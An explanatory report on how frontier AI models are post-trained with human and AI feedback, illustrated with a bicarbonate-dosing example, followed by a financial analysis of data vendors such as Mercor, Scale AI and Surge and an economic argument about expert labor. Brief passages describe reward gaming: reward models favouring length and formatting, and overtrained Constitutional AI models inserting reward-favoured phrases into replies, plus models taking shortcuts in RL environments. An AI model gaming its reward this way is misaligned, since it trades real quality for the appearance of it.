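# Paid human experts and AI feedback in the training of frontier AI models

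## How models learn from human and AI feedback

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train each model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Post-training relies on judgments of the model's output. Developers buy some of these judgments from people, increasingly doctors, lawyers, engineers and PhDs. Data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake recruit these workers and sell their time or the data they produce. Other judgments come from AI models and are known as AI feedback.

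Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of what post-training changes. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

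Part of post-training is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples of good answers. Most of the rest is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The source of the scores therefore strongly affects what the model learns. Scores come from four main sources, all of which can apply to a single medical question.

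The question comes from a training set that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) released with *Rubrics as Rewards*. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, which means that his blood is far too acidic. His base deficit, a measure of how much alkali he lacks, is 40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The reference answer multiplies 40 × 65 × 0.3 to reach 780 mEq, then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky. (This is a training example and not clinical guidance.) Suppose a model writes two answers:

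- Answer A: "Base deficit × weight × 0.3 gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq of this over the first four hours."
- Answer B: "Base deficit × weight × 0.3 gives 780 mEq. Give 780 mEq over the first four hours."

### A person compares the answers

When a labeler who knows some medicine reads two answers and picks the better one, that choice is a preference comparison, the kind of data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI set the pattern for language models with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI first fine-tuned its model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with answers that labelers had written. For another set of 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. Ranking nine outputs yields 36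 pairs, so labelers produced many comparisons from a modest amount of reading.

The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. A comparison contains no such number, only a winner and a loser. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It treats the probability that a labeler prefers A to B as the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

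P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that the labeler prefers A. If the labeler did pick A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.82, or 0.20. If the labeler picked B, the penalty is 1.70, and training makes a much larger adjustment, raising B's reward and lowering A's. After many thousands of pairs, the rewards settle where they best predict the labelers' choices. A reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own because the formula uses only the difference between rewards. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability.

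In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answered 31,000 prompts for which OpenAI had collected no human labels. The people had finished their work by then, and the reward model, which is software that predicts their opinions, scored every answer.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent. A comparison also doesn't record why the labeler preferred one response. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on comparisons are known to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. OpenAI tried to limit the effect of such errors with a penalty that grew as the language model moved away from its fine-tuned starting point. The method worked well enough to change the field. Labelers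 preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### An AI model compares the answers

The Bradley-Terry formula does not require a human to choose between A and B. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a language model make one kind of choice, namely which of two answers was less harmful. The "constitution" in the title was a set of 16 short principles in plain English.

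1. The researchers start with a model that human feedback has already made helpful, with no training against harm. They give it a prompt that somebody wrote to provoke a bad answer, such as a request for help in hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app.
2. They ask the model to criticise its own answer in the light of one principle. It writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
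3. They ask for a revision, and the model now advises against the idea. They repeat the critique and revision with principles drawn at random, four times for each prompt.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
5. This new model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model receives both, along with a randomly drawn principle, as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it attaches to options (A) and (B) become the label, so a close call enters the data as a close call.
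6. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and run reinforcement learning against it, as in RLHF.

People still did part of the work. Human labelers made all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, the feedback model made the 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, and the reward model learned from both sets. People also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts (a model generated the other 140,335), and the researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the model how to apply them. To evaluate the finished models, Bai and colleagues had workers from Surge AI make more than 18,000 comparisons between them. The paper's claim to use no human labels for harm is therefore accurate for training, but it does not cover helpfulness.

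Too much training with this method made the models preachy. They added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to most provocative prompts, because the reward model gave such phrases high scores and reinforcement learning made them more frequent.

One of the 16 principles favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. This helps the feedback model a lot in distinguishing a refusal from a threat, but very little in the bicarbonate question, where it must choose between 150 mEq and 780. Both answers are polite, so to prefer A the model has to draw on medical knowledge from its own training, which it may not have. For comparisons of this sort, the principle's usefulness depends on the model that applies it.

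### A program checks the answer

A short program can score answers to some questions without a judge. Here, it can extract the final dose from each answer and compare it with 150, giving answer A a 1 and answer B a 0. This score is called a verifiable reward. Such rewards can also come from passing a software test or from a formal proof that a checker accepts. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a final stage of post-training, and Lambert, who worked on that project, dates the term to it. DeepSeek's R1 model then made the approach famous. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 percent of what pretraining had used.

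Developers like these rewards because the check costs almost nothing and is much harder to game than a reward model. But the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that a binary reward records only whether the final answer is correct, not the quality of the reasoning behind it. A model that guesses "150 mEq" with no reasoning scores the same 1 as answer A. Somebody also had to supply the reference answer of 150. And this kind of check can't score a reply to a user who asks how to tell this patient's family that he may die, because there is no number to match.

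### An AI judge scores a rubric

Rubrics are an attempt to keep the explicitness of an automatic check on questions of that kind. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, each with a weight. An AI judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the score is the weighted points earned divided by the points available:

score = (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

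Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at Scale AI, a data vendor, give a rubric of seven criteria for the bicarbonate question. Here it is applied to answer A, with the weights they used in training.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | Essential | 1.0 | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Met |
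| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Important | 0.7 | Not met |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 before adjusting the dose | Important | 0.7 | Met |
| Uses the patient's weight and his blood values | Important | 0.7 | Not met |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | Not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Not met |

Answer A earns 2.7 of 5.3 points, a score of 0.51. Answer B, which meets only the first criterion, and the bare guess of 150 mEq, which meets only the second, each score 0.19. If the model adds a sentence to answer A explaining that a full correction at once could overshoot, it gains 1.6 points and its score rises to 0.81. With a rubric, training can reward the explanation as well as the number. A verifiable reward can be seen as a rubric with one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured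 Criteria* describes work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones beat using either alone.

The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This trained better models than adding up scores for individual rubric items, but it made it somewhat harder to see where a score came from.

A judge with a rubric needs less expertise than a judge without one, since most of the hard thinking is in the criteria. In this case, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for some 20,000 medical questions using reference answers already in the data, which the researchers treat as a stand-in for expert supervision. Models trained on rubrics written without reference answers did worse. HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 clinical conversations, took the more expensive approach of having physicians write the criteria.

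### From single answers to RL environments

In the methods described so far, the model writes one answer and receives one score. Developers now also train agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. For this they build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or pieces of software in which the model acts, sees what happens and acts again. Lambert explains that the reward usually arrives only after the whole sequence. An environment for the acidosis case might contain a mock hospital records system. The model would have to find the patient's blood results, work out the dose, notice a conflicting drug and enter the order.

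The score at the end can be an automatic check on the order, a rubric for the accompanying note, or both. Work done in an environment still has to be graded, and someone who knows how a hospital ward works also has to design the task, decide what counts as finishing it and anticipate the shortcuts a model might take.

### A short history of labeling, 2016 to 2024

Labeling for AI began as work that almost anyone could do. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) describes how annotators for self-driving cars labeled camera images with words like "pedestrian" and "stop sign". Scale AI, founded in 2016, started with this kind of labeling. It ran one labeling platform, Remotasks, for computer vision and another, Outlier, for language models, according to Contrary Research's profile of its rival Surge AI.

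Language made the work harder, but at first labelers did not need professional training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. It screened for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, not for medical or legal qualifications. Cultural knowledge could matter, however. In 2022 Surge relabeled a Google collection of Reddit posts that workers in India had sorted by emotion, and concluded that 30 percent of the labels were badly wrong. Surge had an obvious interest in that finding, but at least one error is hard to dispute. The workers had labeled the sarcastic "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love.

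As the models improved, companies began hiring specialists to train them. Programmers were among the first. In 2022, OpenAI contracted Turing, a firm that placed software engineers, to help train its code model Codex. From about 2023 the hiring spread to other professions, and in August 2024 Goldman reported that companies were paying doctors, lawyers, scientists and PhDs to label data. One startup founder told her that over a couple of years, the level of knowledge his company needed had risen from middle school to high school, then college, then expert. William Falcon, who ran the AI platform Lightning AI, called having lawyers label data "a crazy use of legal hours" but thought it unavoidable for anything high-stakes.

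Expert time is still expensive. Contrary Research notes that in August 2026 Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. At $100 an hour, a doctor who spends fifteen minutes on the two bicarbonate answers costs $25, plus the vendor's share. Developers are buying more expert time even though an AI judge can grade the same answers for a few cents or less. By mid-2026, customers were paying Mercor alone at a rate of $2 billion a year.

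## Financial evidence: what data vendors earn and what AI developers spend

Mercor started in 2023 as a staffing agency that used language models to read résumés and interview applicants. In early 2024, Scale AI asked it for 1,200 software engineers to produce training data, because OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were teaching their chatbots to code. The engineers began complaining of missed pay, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to bypass Scale and sell directly to the developers, as The Verge recounted in *Feeding the machine* (2025).

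Mercor's gross revenue, which is what customers pay before Mercor pays its labelers, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to company documents reported in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (2026). That was 70 percent more than in all of 2025. By June, customers were paying at a run rate of $2 billion a year, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor told investors to expect a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to Zhidongxi's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. In November, Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) announced that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double the October 2025 valuation. Part of that money went to employees who sold shares rather than to the company.

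Other vendors grew even faster, from a lower base. Handshake had run a job site for college students and graduates for about a decade before it began selling expert work in early 2025. The gross run rate of its AI business has since reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026 and $5 to $10 million a year earlier, according to two people who knew its finances, cited in The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (2026). Micro1, like Mercor, began by recruiting engineers. Its founder, Ali Ansari, said its annualized revenue was $200 million in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI’s latest 20-something billionaire got his start at L.A. garage sales* (2026). Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, later reported $500 million. Snorkel AI, which came out of a Stanford laboratory and first sold software, launched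 a data business in September 2025. A year later, it claimed a run rate of more than $350 million, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (2026).

Revenue is harder to track for the two older suppliers, Surge AI and Scale. Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 without outside investors, while Scale had $870 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data labeling startup Surge AI reportedly seeking $1B in first capital raise* (2025) and The Verge. The most recent figure for Scale is its expected revenue for 2025, which the company declined to confirm.

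| Vendor | Date | Amount | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Gross revenue over six months | The Information |
| Mercor | June 2026 | About $2 billion | Gross run rate | Zhidongxi |
| Handshake | 2026 | Nearly $1 billion ($550 million in January) | Gross run rate, AI training only | The Information |
| Micro1 | February 2026 | $200 million | Annualized revenue, from the founder | Los Angeles Times |
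| Micro1 | Later in 2026 | $500 million ($100 million eight months earlier) | Gross run rate | Inc. Russia |
| Snorkel AI | September 2026 | Over $350 million (about $20 million a year earlier) | Run rate, mostly finished data | Reuters |
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Revenue for the year | The Verge |
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Revenue for the year | SiliconANGLE |
| Scale AI | 2025 | $2 billion | Revenue the company reportedly expected | The Verge |

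All six companies are private, so these numbers come from founders, anonymous sources and documents the companies prepared for investors. Nearly all of the people who supply them benefit from high figures. The reported dates can also differ. The Verge, citing Reuters, reports that Micro1 reached $100 million in annualized revenue by July 2025, while Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1* reports that it passed that mark by December.

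### Why the figures cannot be added together

The sum of the table's figures would be a poor estimate of the market for expert data, partly because the table includes run rates.

In September 2025 Foody announced that Mercor had reached $500 million in annualized revenue. But if $614 million is 70 percent more than Mercor earned in all of 2025, it earned only about $360 million that year. The two figures are compatible because the business was much smaller in January than in September. Similarly, a run rate of $2 billion in June 2026 means that Mercor took in about $167 million that month, but the half-year total of $614 million means that it averaged only about $89 million in each of the five months before. For a company growing this quickly, the run rate reflects its best month so far, and it becomes a year's revenue only if the next twelve months match that month.

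(The 70 percent itself is easy to misread. Zhidongxi gives it as growth over the same period a year earlier. That would put Mercor's revenue at $360 million in the first half of 2025 alone, a pace of $720 million a year, which doesn't fit with a run rate of $500 million that September.)

The gap between gross and net matters more for anyone who wants to know what a vendor actually earns. Micro1's $500 million is the amount its customers pay. Experts receive 60 to 70 percent of it, or $300 to $350 million, and Micro1 keeps the rest:

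- If experts receive 60 percent: $500 million × 0.4 = $200 million
- If experts receive 70 percent: $500 million × 0.3 = $150 million

Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 keeps 60 to 70 percent of its gross revenue, but gives its net revenue as $150 to $200 million, which is 30 to 40 percent of the gross. The dollar figures are almost certainly right and the percentages reversed, because Mercor keeps a similar share. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

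If Mercor keeps 33 percent of its $2 billion revenue run rate, it has about $660 million a year before paying its own staff. Its $20 billion valuation is ten times its run rate and about thirty times the amount it keeps.

Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network. The contractors' two-thirds share of $614 million is about $410 million, which would be about $80 per expert over six months. Even if the network was half as large in the spring, most of its members must have done little or no paid work.

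Reports on Handshake may also mix gross and net figures. The Verge reported that Handshake passed a run rate of $150 million in November 2025, and The Information reported a gross figure of $550 million for January 2026. The Verge did not say whether its figure was gross or net. It may have been net, because $150 million is 27 percent of $550 million, close to the share that Mercor and Micro1 keep. The business may instead have nearly quadrupled in two months.

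Vendors also sell to one another, so adding up their revenues counts some of the same work twice, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. When Scale hired engineers through Mercor in 2024, money a developer paid Scale could pass to Mercor and appear in the gross revenue of both. Micro1 entered the business similarly, after a labeling company asked it to recruit hundreds of engineers.

Finally, the share of revenue that goes to human experts varies by vendor. Mercor pays contractors about $67 of every $100 it receives from customers. Snorkel sells finished datasets and RL environments at prices not tied to hours, which Ratner told Reuters lets it pay experts more generously while preserving its margins. Micro1 has also begun selling ready-made data, including software-generated descriptions of videos. It can sell some of this data to several customers at once, with a gross margin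 of 80 to 90 percent, so direct costs, including any pay for experts, are only $10 to $20 per $100 of those sales. If the industry moves in this direction, revenue could keep rising while payments to experts stay flat. Mercor expects something similar, since it has told investors that its gross margin will reach 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030.

### Scale AI and the Meta deal

Scale was the best-known data vendor until mid-2025. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company, valuing it at about $29 billion, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work.

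Scale's other customers were Meta's competitors. A developer that orders training data tells its supplier a lot about what its next model is meant to do and where the current one fails. OpenAI and Google worried that Meta would learn their research priorities this way, and SiliconANGLE reported that both had moved work to Surge. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, told The Verge that demand for his company's experts tripled overnight.

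The break was less complete than it first looked. In September 2025 Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, said the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Scale also told The Verge that its data business had grown every month since the deal, and that its data and applications businesses were each bringing in nine figures. Two nine-figure businesses bring in less than $2 billion combined, so to reach the $2 billion it reportedly expected for 2025, Scale would need both to be close to $1 billion, or substantial revenue from elsewhere.

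Scale's applications business builds AI software for companies and governments. In July 2026, Scale hired Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. According to Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, the applications business is on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. Scale AI (2026) announced growth in both and named BP and the Mayo Clinic among its new customers, but gave no revenue figures. Scale's future total revenue will therefore be a poor guide to what developers spend on data, since a growing share will come from software sales.

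Some of the other vendors' new business had moved from Scale, but that can't explain most of their growth. Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million, while Mercor's run rate alone rose by $1.5 billion between September 2025 and June 2026. By then customers had stopped rushing to leave Scale, which was growing again by its own account. Even with the doubts about run rates and double counting, developers were buying much more from vendors in 2026 than in 2024.

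### Dependence on a few customers

About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or some $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the newer developers Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Foody has compared its position to that of the chipmaker Nvidia, which gets 61 percent of its revenue from four customers. (The 61 percent is Nvidia's figure, not Mercor's.)

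Meta was also a Mercor customer until the spring of 2026. In March, attackers breached Mercor by compromising software or a service it relied on (a supply-chain attack). Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July, according to Zhidongxi, which cites Wired. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

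Mercor reached its $2 billion run rate three months after the attack, so orders from other customers must have more than made up for whatever Meta stopped buying. This is evidence of strong demand in 2026, but weaker evidence that a vendor could survive losing two or three large customers at once. Appen's history is a reason for caution. The Australian labeling company got 80 percent of its revenue from Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon. As those customers' needs changed, its market value fell 97 percent, from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by late 2025.

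Mercor still gets 90% of its revenue from foundation-model makers, but it is looking for other buyers. It forecasts that AI startups and large companies will bring in more revenue than the model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will drop below a third by 2030. Its fundraising material lists the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup in which Foody had personally invested. Deeptune's staff had spent two years recreating business software for AI agents to practise in. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (2026). Mercor was raising money when it made these forecasts and plans.

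Some buyers have also become part-owners of data vendors. Ámbito reported that two AI laboratories, along with companies that already do business with Micro1, invested in its funding round of more than $100 million, which valued it at $4 billion. A small stake gives an investor much less of the company than Meta's 49 percent of Scale, but a rival might have the same concern about sharing its training plans with Micro1 that Scale's customers had about Scale.

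### What the developers spend

The buyers disclose less than the sellers. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it plans to list its shares and had to file an S-1 prospectus with the American securities regulator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists Anthropic's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Most of the research cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that run AI models. The three categories do not show payments for data separately.

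Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Its spending on data therefore could not have exceeded about $5.3 billion, which also had to cover salaries, marketing, offices and everything else.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the period, so the company's costs were about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.95 billion, and partner fees and marketing for roughly another $3 billion. That leaves roughly $5 billion for salaries, data and all other costs. Anthropic spent less than that on data, probably far less, but the published totals don't list data spending separately.

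According to the sellers' accounts, all the foundation-model makers together paid Mercor about $560 million in those six months. Even if Anthropic had paid all of it, the total would have equalled only 6 percent of Anthropic's compute bill. Anthropic's actual share must have been smaller, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also top customers.

Estimates for the whole industry differ widely. The figure of more than $10 billion a year comes from *Feeding the machine* and refers to 2025. According to the article, there are "no good statistics", and the figure is a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders, who attribute the vast majority of the spending to about five companies. The vendor revenues in the table fall far short of it. Scale expected $2 billion for 2025 and Mercor earned about $360 million. Surge had passed $1 billion the year before, and Handshake and Micro1 were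 still small. For the total to reach $10 billion, Surge must have grown enormously, or the estimate must include a lot of spending on other vendors, licences for existing data or the developers' own labeling teams.

Will Depue gives a lower estimate for a later date. His essay *A Stargate for Data*, which argues for a huge national effort to collect data, puts total spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' in-house work. He does not explain how he arrived at this figure. Either spending on in-house work and licensing is very large, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

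The research firm Gartner gives a still lower estimate for spending on AI data, less than $1 billion in 2025, rising to almost $6.5 billion in 2027, according to another Inc. Russia report. Surge alone sold more than $1 billion of data and labor in 2024, so Gartner must be counting something narrower. Based on the three estimates, I think vendors received several billion dollars in 2025 and more in 2026, but the estimates don't support a more precise figure.

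All of these totals are small compared with the cost of compute. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in six months than Depue thinks all developers pay all vendors in a year. Some of that money went to serving customers, but Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use, a rate of almost $12 billion a year.

Spending on compute has grown at a similar speed. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier. Mercor's run rate quadrupled in the nine months to June, but Mercor was taking business from rivals, so total spending on data probably grew more slowly. A developer could have tripled its data budget in this period while data's share of its costs stayed flat or fell. The vendors' growth is therefore good evidence that developers buy more expert work than before, but not that they have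 shifted money to it from chips.

Depue expects such a shift. He forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require his $7 billion figure to almost double every year for four years. He starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase both model size and the amount of data. He reasons that free text on the internet is running out, so developers will have to start paying for data and will spend a significant fraction of their compute budgets on it. The step from quantity to price is weak, because scaling laws relate amounts of text to amounts of computation and don't imply that a developer should spend similar sums on the two. If AI models can produce part of the extra data cheaply, the quantity could rise as Depue expects without a proportional rise in spending.

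### What the money bought

Even an exact total of payments to data vendors would not show what developers bought. A payment can cover an hour of a doctor's time grading answers, a rubric written by a lawyer, a test that is never used in training, or a copy of a company's files.

Reselling companies' internal data has become a business in its own right. Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year buying such data and reselling it to model developers, who use it to build realistic simulations of office work. It pays between $100,000 and $2 million for the data of one medium-sized company. VanHack, a recruitment firm, sold it Slack messages, internal documents and customer records. Micro1 also offered $12.5 million for part of the operating data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, compared with Google's offer of $10 million. A data vendor's revenue therefore counts the resale of messages by employees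 who were not hired as expert labelers, along with expert work such as a doctor's grading of AI answers.

Other spending has little to do with professional knowledge. Micro1 pays hundreds of people to film themselves handling objects at home, as training material for robots. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that developers still buy the older kinds of data as well as rubrics and environments, and that purchases of all of them keep increasing. The growth in the table therefore reflects more than the growth of expert supervision, though experts clearly account for much of it.

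The vendors' own products also combine human work and AI feedback. At Snorkel, experts devise scenarios, tasks and rubrics, and AI models then do much of the quality checking. Ratner expects all useful training data to have some human input for the foreseeable future, and all of it to need automated methods as well. He has a commercial interest in this forecast because he sells that combination, but it does describe what his customers are paying for.

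Mercor, which sells human expertise, spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody. That comparison excludes contractors, who cost far more than either if they still receive two-thirds of revenue. Some of the money developers pay Mercor for human judgment therefore goes back to AI companies to pay for computation.

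## Economic argument: what spending on experts can and cannot show

Developers pay data vendors several billion dollars a year, although an AI judge will grade an answer for a few cents. It is tempting to infer that AI feedback doesn't work well enough on some tasks. Written out, the inference runs:

1. Where an expert's judgment and an AI model's judgment are equally good, developers buy the cheaper one.
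2. Expert judgment costs far more than AI judgment.
3. Developers still buy expert judgment.
4. Therefore, there are tasks on which AI feedback is not good enough.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "expert judgment" means the same thing in each of them.

### Testing the premises

AI feedback is cheaper than expert feedback, even on longer tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a model's attempt at one task to grow within a year from about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to about 500,000. At their price of $15 per million tokens, an attempt of that length costs $7.50. An AI judge would cost the same if it wrote as much as the model it was grading, which is more than a judge should normally need. Mercor says it pays its experts an average of $111 an hour, according to the Swedish article *Så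 mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS. At that rate, $7.50 buys about four minutes of an expert's time, which is too little to review an attempt of that length.

Developers also try to limit what they pay. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One founder told them that developers had recently brought much more of this work in-house, partly to avoid vendors' margins. A company that cares about those margins would presumably not pay a doctor for grades it believed a model could supply. But a developer that has never compared doctors with an AI judge on drug interactions may not know that a model could supply the grades, and so may keep paying the doctors.

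The claim that developers are buying judgment is much weaker. In a 2026 talk, published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's Brendan Foody said customers most often buy by the task, meaning a prompt with a rubric or software test. Software then typically marks the answers. Supplying experts by the hour, for customers to organise, has become a small part of the business.

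Some of the human judgment that developers pay for is really AI feedback. Contractors who train OpenAI's models told 404 Media that some of them use AI to grade answers and write comments, according to Mondo's *Apsurd u AI industriji*. Project rules forbid this and even ban Grammarly and AI translators, and contractors who break the rules lose the work. The ban is some evidence that developers don't consider human and AI grades interchangeable.

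The premises therefore support the broader conclusion that experts supply something developers can't yet get from a model at the same quality. That something may or may not be grading answers.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes when a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, as with butter and margarine, and complements when it raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Expert work can be a substitute for AI feedback or a complement to it, depending on the job. A doctor who picks the better of two answers competes with an AI judge, but one who writes a rubric for the judge to apply benefits from it, because a rubric is worth more when it costs almost nothing to use.

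An illustrative example shows how far spending can diverge from the division of labor. A developer pays experts $90 an hour to write rubrics for 10,000 tasks, at three hours each. The model then writes 64 answers to each task, and the developer uses every task in five training passes, which makes 3.2 million answers to score. (The 64 and the five come from Erdil and colleagues, who took the 64 from the training of DeepSeek-R1. The other figures are invented.)

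| Work | Quantity | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write rubrics | 10,000 | $270 | $2.7 million |
| An AI judge scores the answers | 3.2 million | $0.02 | $64,000 |
| Experts score the answers instead | 3.2 million | $15 | $48 million |

If the developer uses the AI judge, it spends $2.76 million in total, about 98 percent of which goes to experts. But the AI makes every judgment of the model's output. Someone who looked only at the spending would wrongly conclude that people did nearly all the supervising.

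The 98 percent figure excludes the cost of producing the answers. Erdil and colleagues estimate this at $2,400 per task, based on 64 answers of 500,000 tokens each, repeated over five passes, at $15 per million tokens. For 10,000 tasks, that adds $24 million and reduces the experts' share of the total cost to about 10 percent.

Cheaper AI judging can also raise spending on experts. Suppose, ignoring compute again, that the developer orders a task only if it expects the improvement in its model to be worth more than the task costs. When experts do the scoring, a task costs $5,070, made up of $270 for the rubric and $4,800 for 320 scores. If only 200 tasks are worth that much, experts earn about $1 million. With an AI judge, a task costs $276.40, of which experts still earn $270 for the rubric. If 10,000 tasks are worth that, experts earn $2.7 million, even though they no longer do any scoring.

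An AI judge can also reduce what experts earn. If 1,000 tasks had been worth $5,070 each, experts would have earned about $5.1 million before the switch, and the AI judge would have cut their income almost in half. At about 530 tasks, their income would have stayed the same. Whether cheap judging raises or lowers experts' income depends on how many worthwhile tasks were too expensive to grade before, and only the developers could know that.

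The AI judge in this example works perfectly well, but a gap could remain one step earlier if no model could have written the rubrics. Foody argues that this is the case. He says that when a developer wants to improve Anthropic's model Fable, Fable can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half of them right and half wrong, which is too much noise for training. This is a seller's rough impression rather than a measurement, but it places the gap in deciding what a good answer looks like. Foody adds that an AI assistant makes the expert who writes the rubric much more efficient. If the assistant cut the three hours in the example to one and a half, experts would earn half as much unless the developer ordered twice as many tasks.

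Tasks and compute are complements too. Erdil and colleagues, whose company sells RL environments, argue that it makes little sense to spend only $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of compute, because a poor task wastes the compute. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000. In 2026 Foody gave a range of $50 to $10,000, with $2,000 as an example price for legal tasks, so the prediction looks about right for the expensive end of the market.

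Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly concluded in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that a developer could reasonably spend about as much on an environment, to within a factor of ten, as on the compute to train with it. But it guessed that the compute for a hard software task cost only $10 to $1,000, which would justify a much smaller budget. Both arguments explain why developers want good tasks, but not why people have to write them, since developers could spend the same money on a model that wrote equally good ones.

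### Other reasons to pay experts

Some purchases involve no grading. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites, often at about $20,000 each, for its ChatGPT agent to practise on. OpenAI pays for each website once and can reuse it for later models. Even with a perfect AI judge, a developer would still need websites for its agent to practise on and questions for it to answer.

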